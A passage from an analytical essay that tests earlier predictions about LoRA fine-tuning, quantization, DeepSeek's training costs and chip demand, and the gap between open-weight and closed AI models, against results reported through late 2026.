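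With small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning if it was applied to all the layers. The adapter's placement mattered more than its size. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward networks. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and in some cases when each training step used a large batch of examples. It is therefore poorly suited to pre-training, which uses trillions of tokens.

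Thinking Machines also calculated how much computation LoRA saves. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to the previous layer, and N² to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA skips the last of these but adds 6Nr for its thin matrices. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, the total is 67% of that for full fine-tuning. The fraction saved is the same for small and large laboratories, but a small laboratory may be able to train the model only because LoRA also saves memory.

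The strongest result was for reinforcement learning, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and his colleagues explain that this kind of training provides little information to learn. If the only feedback is whether an answer was right, each attempt provides at most about one bit. Their run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store that much information.

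Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells fine-tuning as a service. Other work only partly supports them. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on very hard mathematics problems. LoRA scored 79.3% at rank 1 and 78.1% at rank 8, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning, but it collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. Schulman's team saw no such collapse with the same base model at that rank, but they tuned the learning rate for each setting, while Kazakov and Javat kept one recipe throughout. On a set of logic puzzles, LoRA scored only 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning, though this was a single run.

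LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways. A developer who tests an adapter on one task therefore can't assume that it will behave like a fully fine-tuned model on others.

### One model, thousands of adapters

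The use that Hu and colleagues had in mind also became common. They had pointed out that if a provider adds each customer's correction to the weights, it can't easily process requests from different customers in the same batch. In 2023, two systems, Punica and S-LoRA, solved this by keeping the corrections separate from the weights. The server multiplies the whole batch by the shared matrix W, then adds each customer's correction. At rank 8 and a width of 4,096, this increases the number of multiplications for that matrix by only 0.4%.

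According to Kazakov and Javat, a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3 8B has 22 million parameters, which take up 44 megabytes at two bytes each. A thousand such adapters and one copy of the model take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A thousand fully fine-tuned copies would need 16 terabytes, or 200 of those GPUs. This saving comes from sharing one model among many customers, so someone using a single adapter at home doesn't get it, though they still save memory during training.

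Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang now include this feature, and providers also offer LoRA training. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that lets customers control the training algorithm while the company manages the GPUs. *ALTO* (2026) reports that LoRA is widely used on cloud platforms and in programs people run on their own machines. Apple uses it on its devices. The language model it introduced for iPhones in 2024 has about 3 billion parameters, and the phone loads a different adapter for each task, such as summarizing or proofreading. Each adapter takes up tens of megabytes, so Apple can offer many functions without storing a separate model for each.

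### What the base model contributes

The predictions of 2023 left out how much an adapter depends on its base model, although Dettmers and colleagues' own results already showed this dependence. They fine-tuned four sizes of LLaMA on eight datasets and tested them on MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla had scored 67.6%.

| LLaMA size | Before fine-tuning | Guanaco's training data | Best of the eight datasets |
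|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| 13B | 46.9 | 46.4 | 51.4 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.9 |

The data that made Guanaco a good chatbot barely changed its exam results, and slightly lowered them for the three larger sizes. Even after fine-tuning on the best dataset, which closely resembled the exam, no model scored higher than the next size up did without fine-tuning. At least for knowledge, this is strong evidence against Sernau's claim that quick improvements to small models would overcome their disadvantage in size.

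Reinforcement learning can improve a model much more, but it also depends on what the model can already do. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a LoRA variant that can adapt a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by training only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training them on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

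Thirteen parameters are too few to store what a course in arithmetic teaches, so the model must have learned nearly everything it needed before the adapter existed. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates, and that Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama. They suggest that Qwen may have been pre-trained on similar problems.

Kazakov and Javat found a larger difference between base models. Their best LoRA results were 2.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3% for Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, using the same method and problems that took Qwen3 8B to 79.3%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the correct answers a model produces, and these two probably produced too few on such hard problems. On the easier MATH collection, Llama reached about 30% and Qwen 78%. All three models have about the same number of parameters and need similar hardware to adapt, but Alibaba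 trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as either of the others.

An adapter's owner also depends on the base model staying available. The thin matrices are corrections to one model's weights, so they generally don't work with another model. Outside developers have been able to train adapters for Apple's on-device model since 2025, but Apple requires a new adapter for each version. If the base model's weights are downloadable, the owner can at least keep using the old version.

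### Whether open developers overtook Google and OpenAI

Sernau's prediction that open developers would eclipse OpenAI had no deadline and applied only if OpenAI did not change its approach, so it can never be fully disproved. By late 2026, open developers had not eclipsed the leading closed ones. The best open-weight models still trailed by several months on Epoch AI's index, and people kept paying for closed models. Hassabis was right to reject the memo's conclusion, although his own bet on Google runs until 2033.

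Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models had fallen behind the American frontier and that some open Chinese models were outperforming them, less than a year after Gemini 3 had beaten all its rivals. By December, Google was back among the leaders with Gemini 4. But Google had not fallen behind in the way Sernau described. The strongest Chinese open-weight models came from companies that trained large new models from scratch, which he had called the hard path. Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter models he admired.

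The "equalizing factor" prediction holds up better because it was narrower. QLoRA closed much of the gap between corporations and small teams in the ability to fine-tune a medium-sized model. It did not reduce the cost of making that model, and corporations could use the same method. Dettmers and colleagues gave no measure of the "resource gap," so the relative position of corporations and small teams can be judged only on fine-tuning.

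Sernau also called Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its model for free. This was reasonable in May 2023, when most of them were building on LLaMA, but Meta later shared that advantage with Alibaba. In studies from 2025 and 2026, Thinking Machines, Avinash, Islam, Morris and colleagues, and Kazakov and Javat all adapted Alibaba's Qwen models, and all but Avinash also used Llama. Switching was easy because the same LoRA software works with both.

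## Quantization: the authors who predicted both outcomes

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. This lets someone with one graphics card run a model that used to be too large for it, and lets a company with thousands of cards serve more customers from each. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) anticipated both results in *LLM.int8()*, a quantization paper published a year before QLoRA, which had the same lead author. They expected their method to help the researchers with the least resources, but warned that it might also widen the gap between rich and poor organizations.

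### Rounding with a scale factor

To store a group of weights in 4 bits each, a program can divide the largest absolute value in the group by 7. The result is a scale factor, s. The program then divides each weight w by s and rounds to the nearest whole number:

q = round(w / s), where s = max|w| / 7

Every q lies between −7 and 7, so it fits in 4 bits. Multiplying q by s gives back an approximate weight. Suppose the weights are 0.12, −0.43, 0.70 and 0.31. Then s is 0.1, the program stores 1, −4, 7 and 3, and the model uses 0.1, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.3.

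A single large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of its group. If the third weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, s would be 1 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Programs therefore use small groups, often of 128 weights, each with its own scale factor. A 16-bit scale factor for every 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, and rounding its weights to 8 bits halves that. At 4 bits it needs 35 gigabytes, plus about one gigabyte of scale factors, so it fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards but not quite on a single RTX 5090.

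### Outliers in large models

Rounding the weights saves memory. To do the arithmetic in 8 bits, a chip must also round the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Dettmers and colleagues found that a few activations in large models were up to 20 times as large as the rest. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers appeared in every layer. A text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of them, but they all fell in the same six positions in the list of numbers that represents each token.

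The model depended on these outliers. Setting them to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600% to 1,000%, while setting randomly chosen positions to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

LLM.int8() handles the outliers separately. It finds positions with any activation of 6 or more and multiplies those in 16 bits. It multiplies the remaining 99.9% of values in 8 bits, with a scale factor for each row of activations and each column of weights, then adds the two results. The table compares perplexity with and without this correction.

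| Parameters | No rounding | Simple 8-bit rounding | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

With simple rounding to 8 bits, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, so 8-bit arithmetic would have been useful mainly for small models. LLM.int8() removed this disadvantage for models of up to 175 billion parameters. It could slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but it roughly doubled the speed of matrix multiplications as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model.

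### The impact statement

Dettmers and colleagues expected the main effect to be access to models that had not fit into GPU memory before. They listed the largest models that various machines could run. Several were from OPT, a family Meta had released that year.

| Hardware | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 80 GB each | OPT-175B | OPT-175B |
| Eight RTX 3090s, 24 GB each | OPT-66B | OPT-175B |
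| Four RTX 3090s, 24 GB each | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Free Google Colab, 12 GB | GPT-2 1.3B | T5-11B |

Quantization did not let the best-equipped machine run any model it couldn't already run. But in the same statement, Dettmers and colleagues pointed out that organizations with many GPUs could now serve more models on the same hardware, "which might increase the disparities between resource-rich and poor organizations."

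In their prediction about access, Dettmers and colleagues named the beneficiaries, the models and the hardware, so anyone with eight RTX 3090s could test it immediately. They also tied the benefit to the public release of large models, a condition missing from the LoRA predictions of 2023.

The warning about disparities was too vague to test. It gave no measure, size or date, and because it said "might", even a narrowing gap would not have contradicted it. It was still useful because it identified a way for rich organizations to benefit that enthusiasts for local models often overlook. A testable version could have predicted whether cost per token would fall more for a lone user or a busy provider.

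### Whether larger models lose less

Who benefits from quantization also depends on which models still work well after rounding. Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, predicted that larger models would lose less accuracy. They trained versions of the early language model RoBERTa with 3 to 24 layers, each for about 12 days. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rounded the weights to 8, 6 or 4 bits.

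The larger models lost less accuracy when compressed. For almost every memory budget, the best choice was a heavily compressed large model rather than a lightly compressed small one. This helped people whose hardware had little memory, provided that someone else trained the large model and released it.

Later results mostly agree. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, rounded the weights of three Llama 3.1 models to 4 bits and ran the models on two collections of tests. The table shows how much of the 16-bit score each model kept.

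| Model | Easier collection | Harder collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0% | 98.9% |

The differences can be much larger for very small models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from 8 to 4 bits lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 73.1% to 72.7%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 21.3% to 12.8%.

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using six quantization methods. Accuracy rose with a model's total size in bits. But uncertainty best predicted whether a model's answers were right in medium-sized models at 4 bits, so the largest model was not the best on every measure.

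The strongest evidence against Li and colleagues' prediction comes from a narrow experiment. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that models use to retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. When they rounded these heads to 4 bits, the rest of the network made up for 45% of the damage in a model with 410 million parameters, but only 9% in a model with 12 billion.

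These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because Gupta and colleagues tried to cause the same amount of damage at every model size. In two of their six models, they could not reach that amount even by rounding 40 heads in one and 170 in the other. Larger models may therefore be damaged less by rounding but be worse at compensating for the damage, and a model could lose a particular skill while still scoring well on average.

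*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) also found a larger penalty in a conventional model with 730 million parameters than in one with 194 million. Both models are far smaller than those in most of the other comparisons.

### Whether longer training makes rounding worse

Li and colleagues had also checked whether their larger models were easier to round only because they were less fully trained. They rounded versions from different points in training and found little difference. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, reached the opposite conclusion after training 465 models. Most had between 30 and 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the loss that rounding adds after training:

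δ = K × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

δ is the added loss, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. K, a, b and c are positive constants. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mostly on the number of training tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as P falls. At some point, further training makes the rounded model worse, even though the unrounded one is still improving.

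*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) similarly projected that same month that models trained on 100 trillion tokens, especially small ones, might lose too much quality at low precision. This would have hurt local users, who depend on small models with very long training, such as Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tested the idea on much larger training runs, of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed fairly constant for most of its training on 11 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end.

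Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated some of Kumar and colleagues' experiments. With the original learning-rate schedule, the damage from quantization grew with the amount of training text. When they instead kept the rate constant until a final drop, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and hardly at all in a 160-million-parameter model. Kaplan's team had made a similar mistake with its learning-rate schedule in 2020.

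Training length still seems to matter somewhat. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, trained 268 models with rounding switched on, so the weights could adapt to it. With 4-bit weights and activations, the loss added by rounding fell by 34% as models grew from 74 to 594 million parameters, and rose by 22% as training text grew from 10 to 100 billion tokens. By their formula, doubling a model's size offsets the effect of nearly eight times as much text.

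Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model but under 40 for the 405B one. Both predictions therefore imply that the 8B model should lose the most, so we can't use its result to determine which cause matters more. But it lost only 1% to 4% of its score, at nearly twice the highest ratio of tokens to parameters that Kumar and colleagues tested, so long training has not made 4-bit models useless.

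### Four-bit models at home

In October 2022, Elias Frantar and colleagues published GPTQ, which made 4-bit rounding practical for very large models. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and, as it rounds the weights, adjusts those it has not yet rounded to offset earlier errors. If two weights are both 0.44, their inputs are always equal, and the scale factor is 0.1, simple rounding turns both into 0.4, so their sum falls from 0.88 to 0.8. GPTQ rounds one to 0.4 and adds the missing 0.04 to the other, which becomes 0.48 and rounds to 0.5. The sum is then 0.9, much closer to the original 0.88.

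In March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs 4-bit models on ordinary laptops. It reduced the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 26 gigabytes to about 7. Seven months after the LLM.int8() paper, people without a graphics card could run a model as good as GPT-3.

Developers later began releasing 4-bit models themselves. OpenAI stored most of the weights of its gpt-oss models in 4-bit form in 2025, so the larger model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA released the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions.

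These official versions perform well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares NVIDIA's newer Super model at 4 and 16 bits on 13 measures. The 4-bit version scored 0.15 points lower on average. It matched the 16-bit version on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but scored 2.4 points lower on a test of using a computer's command line and 1.1 points lower on factual knowledge.

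Files from other sources vary more. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized models in public collections that don't work at all. Even working versions differ in quality. In *EfficientLLM* (2025), Yuan, Sun and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters and found that 4-bit rounding cut memory and energy use by a factor of up to 3.9 but lowered average scores by 3% to 5%. The score of a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had adapted from Qwen fell from 0.472 to 0.436. Kurtić and colleagues used a carefully tuned version of GPTQ and kept 99% of the same model's score on reasoning tests. The tests differ, but the quality of a file that a home user downloads may also depend on how carefully a stranger prepared it.

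Four-bit models are also faster for a single user, because the chip has less data to read for each token. Kurtić and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B on an A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card. Writing 1,024 tokens of code took 24.5 seconds at 16 bits and 9.7 seconds at 4 bits, or 42 and 106 tokens per second.

### Low precision in data centers

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues noted that no GPU supported 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent a wider range of values than 8-bit integers. NVIDIA added support for them with the H100 later that year and added 4-bit arithmetic with its Blackwell generation. By NVIDIA's specifications, the B200, a Blackwell GPU, performs about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 4.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 9 quadrillion at 4 bits.

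Low-precision arithmetic can also make training cheaper, which matters most to developers with large training budgets. Kumar and colleagues predicted that 7 to 8 bits would usually be best, whatever the budget. They expected developers not to go below 4 bits, because models would then have to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost precision.

DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training in 2024, and NVIDIA then moved to 4 bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens closely matched an 8-bit version but was slightly worse at coding. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA describes training a 550-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 20 trillion tokens, also mostly in 4 bits.

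To measure how much 4-bit training reduced the model's quality, NVIDIA copied the unfinished model at three points and trained the copies for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies', a smaller gap than NVIDIA had seen in smaller models. To keep training accurate, NVIDIA left the last 16 of 108 layers and several other parts in higher precision.

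Training at 4 bits therefore works at a larger scale than Kumar and colleagues could test. This result does not refute their estimate that 7 to 8 bits requires the least compute for a given loss, because NVIDIA compared losses after the same amount of text, not the compute needed to reach the same loss. NVIDIA also has not gone below 4 bits, the precision at which Kumar and colleagues expected developers to stop.

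The RTX 5090 also has 4-bit arithmetic, but this helps one person little when generating text, because the card spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A provider makes much better use of 4-bit arithmetic by processing requests in large batches. The person at home benefits mainly while the card is processing a long prompt, because it can handle many tokens at once.

### Who gained in cost and in ability

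Kurtić and colleagues measured how much quantization reduced the cost of handling one request at a time, for a lone user, and how much it raised the number of requests that the same GPUs could handle together, for a busy provider. The table averages their results over seven uses, such as chat and summarization. It shows the saving from 4-bit weights for single requests, and the increase from the better of the 4-bit and 8-bit versions for many requests.

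| Model and GPU | One request at a time | Many requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, A6000 | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B, A6000 | 3.0-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B, A100 | 2.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B, H100 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B, A100 | 6.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 | 5.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

In every case, the cost of single requests fell by a larger factor. The largest savings came from needing fewer GPUs, which for the 405B model fell from 16 at 16 bits to 4 at 4 bits. On this measure, quantization slightly reduced the disparity that worried Dettmers and colleagues. But the comparison may understate the provider's gain, because Kurtić and colleagues kept the number of GPUs fixed when testing many requests. Their chips also lacked 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which has since given busy providers a further advantage.

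The provider's costs also remained far lower. With Llama 3.1 70B on H100s, a dollar paid for 18 code completions run one at a time, or about 1,000 in a busy system. Quantization raised these figures to 38 and about 2,000, so the busy system was still more than 50 times cheaper per request. Large providers probably also saved the most money in total, because they process the most tokens.

Quantization let people with little GPU memory run models they couldn't run before. A 24-gigabyte card can hold at most 12 billion parameters at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it can hold Qwen3-32B with memory left over. A provider with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs could already run that model, and quantization let the provider serve more people at once.

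## DeepSeek in January 2025: a prediction made by the stock market

DeepSeek's V3 model combined a mixture of experts with 8-bit training and several methods the company had developed itself. When DeepSeek released it in late December 2024, it also published how little GPU time the training had taken. Investors barely reacted for a month. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason at length before answering. A week later, investors sold so many NVIDIA shares that the company lost $593 billion in market value in a day. They apparently expected cheaper AI to need fewer chips, but several well-known people in the industry publicly predicted the opposite.

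### What DeepSeek reported

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training the model, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

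Meta had used 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, judged that the two models performed similarly and so estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 11.

The mixture of experts can explain nearly all of this saving. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and Llama 405 billion, so training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, a ratio of 11.5. Dividing these totals by GPU time gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip for both companies. DeepSeek's chips could do 8-bit arithmetic up to twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used, but sparse models lose time moving data between experts, especially over slow connections. DeepSeek reduced that loss by having the chips exchange data while they computed. Its other improvements therefore seem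 mostly to have offset the drawbacks of a sparse model on H800s. Multiplying the techniques' advertised gains together would have overestimated the total.

Another of DeepSeek's methods, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. With standard attention, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. It stores only 576: a compressed list of 512, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and 64 that encode position. At two bytes per number, the stored data for a 100,000-token text takes up about 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama 3.1 405B. As with quantization, a provider can use the saved memory to serve more customers at once.

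### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier version of the model during the final run, so the cost of any failed attempts would be part of the research it didn't count. It also fine-tuned V3 partly on material from its R1 series, which had its own development costs.

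The assumed rent also does not show how much hardware DeepSeek owned. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. At the implied price of $20,000 each, the 2,048 GPUs used for V3 would have cost about $41 million. They would have been only 4% of the reported total.

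The $5.6 million is more fairly compared with the cost of other final training runs, though many people compared it with the billions that American companies had spent on everything they did. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, and Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. Even the comparison in GPU-hours is rough, because Meta released its model five months earlier and chose a dense design to keep training stable. The training data also differed, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not account for this.

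### What people expected

On January 27, NVIDIA's shares fell by 17%, the largest one-day loss of value for any company on Wall Street. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters report by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, said investors feared that a cheap Chinese model would threaten the dominance of companies like NVIDIA. A share price depends on all of a company's expected future profits, so the fall could mean that investors expected profits to be about a sixth lower than before, or just that they had become less sure of them. The prediction was clearly unfavorable to NVIDIA, but it had no date attached.

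Other people expected the leading developers to lose ground. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the correct lesson from DeepSeek was that open-source models were surpassing proprietary ones. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a reply to Amodei on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggested that Chinese models might soon take the lead. Neither prediction was about developers with small budgets, although many people said DeepSeek had a small budget.

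In his January 29 essay, Amodei argued that developers would spend the savings on better models. He thought more capable models were so valuable that companies would keep increasing their budgets rather than cut them. This is the performance effect, with the added claim that developers prefer better models to saving money.

He also denied that V3 was unusually cheap. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, and he thought DeepSeek had at best matched that trend.

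A week later, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim made a similar argument in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They expected companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to use DeepSeek's discoveries to train even stronger models, unless those companies had already made the same discoveries in secret. Heim had helped develop the distinction between the access and performance effects in 2023.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had argued that a shortage of chips was pushing Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods and might be speeding up China's progress. Lin and Heim also disagreed with this, arguing that if scarcity were such an advantage, startups with little computing power would be leading the field.

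### The Jevons paradox

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded on the day of the crash that "as AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket," according to Fortune (2025). He called this the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Bank of America analysts cited the same idea the next day.

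Suppose a service answers a million questions a day on 1,000 chips, and a new technique cuts the computation per answer to a tenth. The service now needs 100 chips to answer the same number of questions. If lower prices raise usage to 5 million questions a day, it needs 500 chips, half as many as before the technique. If usage rises to 20 million, it needs 2,000 chips, twice as many as before.

The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to price. If a technique makes computation g times as efficient, prices fall in proportion, and use is proportional to price^−ε, then

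chips needed afterwards / chips needed before = g^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand. With g = 10, the two cases above correspond to ε = 0.7 and ε = 1.3. Total use rises in both, so Nadella could have been right about use even if NVIDIA had sold fewer chips. To predict a rise in chip sales, he would have needed to claim that ε was above 1, but he gave no estimate of ε in his post.

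Nadella expected people to use AI more because it was cheaper, which would benefit a cloud provider like Microsoft. Amodei instead expected developers to train stronger models because they could get more for their money, which would benefit frontier developers like Anthropic.

### Demand for chips by late 2026

Investors were wrong if they expected NVIDIA to sell less. In the quarter that ended the day before the crash, NVIDIA had revenue of $39.3 billion and net income of $22.1 billion. dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, both nearly triple the earlier figures.

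The share price rose much less. It was about $159 after those results, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*, compared with $143 before the crash and $118 after it. An investor who sold at the close on the day of the crash missed a gain of about a third. The shares had been considerably higher until late October 2026, when a scandal unrelated to chip demand began. The chief executive resigned soon afterward.

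Amodei's prediction about spending was also fairly accurate. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing Financial Times figures, reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. They may spend up to $740 billion over the whole year. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* gives a total of $410 billion for 2025. Most of the money went on chips and data centers. But this spending covers both training and serving, and companies don't publish how they use their efficiency savings, so outsiders can't check Amodei's stronger claim that the savings go entirely into smarter models.

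There is also evidence for Nadella's prediction. Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, and by October the figure was 1.3 quadrillion. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a Mozilla estimate that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in the three years to 2026. If people had wanted only that level of quality, use would have had to grow 50-fold to keep total spending from falling.

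None of this proves that cheaper AI caused the rise in demand for chips. Reasoning models and agents produce far more tokens per task than the chatbots of 2024, so part of the growth in tokens came from a new way of using models. The boom had also started before the crash. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project, six days earlier. Some of the spending reflects higher prices, since Mint reports that a shortage had made memory chips much more expensive. Demand might have grown just as much without DeepSeek, or more slowly. The sales figures are enough to rule out a fall in demand, but not to estimate ε.

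### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, it counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
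|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. LeCun's claim that open models were surpassing proprietary ones was therefore wrong on this measure, both when he made it and almost two years later. Open models also show little sign of lasting catch-up, because Llama 3.1 405B had been about as close to the frontier before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Still, open developers kept up with companies whose spending was growing very fast, and DeepSeek's methods helped. Moonshot, for example, used latent attention and a mixture of experts very similar to DeepSeek's in its 2025 model, Kimi K2.

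The size of the lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four and probably six months behind, because he thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice. The gap is especially large in cybersecurity and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

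The lag in performance was unusually small around the time of R1. In Mozilla's figures, the average gap was 8 percentage points in January 2024, almost zero in February 2025 and 3.3 points in 2026. This fits another of Amodei's predictions. He thought R1 had appeared at a temporary "crossover point", when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a little spending brought large gains. He expected that as everyone spent more, fewer companies would soon be able to make good reasoning models.

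Amodei was right that the leaders would pull ahead again, but wrong that others would drop out. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists reasoning models from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek that scored 52 to 54 in April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60.

### Who makes the leading open models

Chinese companies gained the most ground among open developers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of 18 key open-weight models. The eight from 2023 and 2024 came from Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. None came from a university or a volunteer group.

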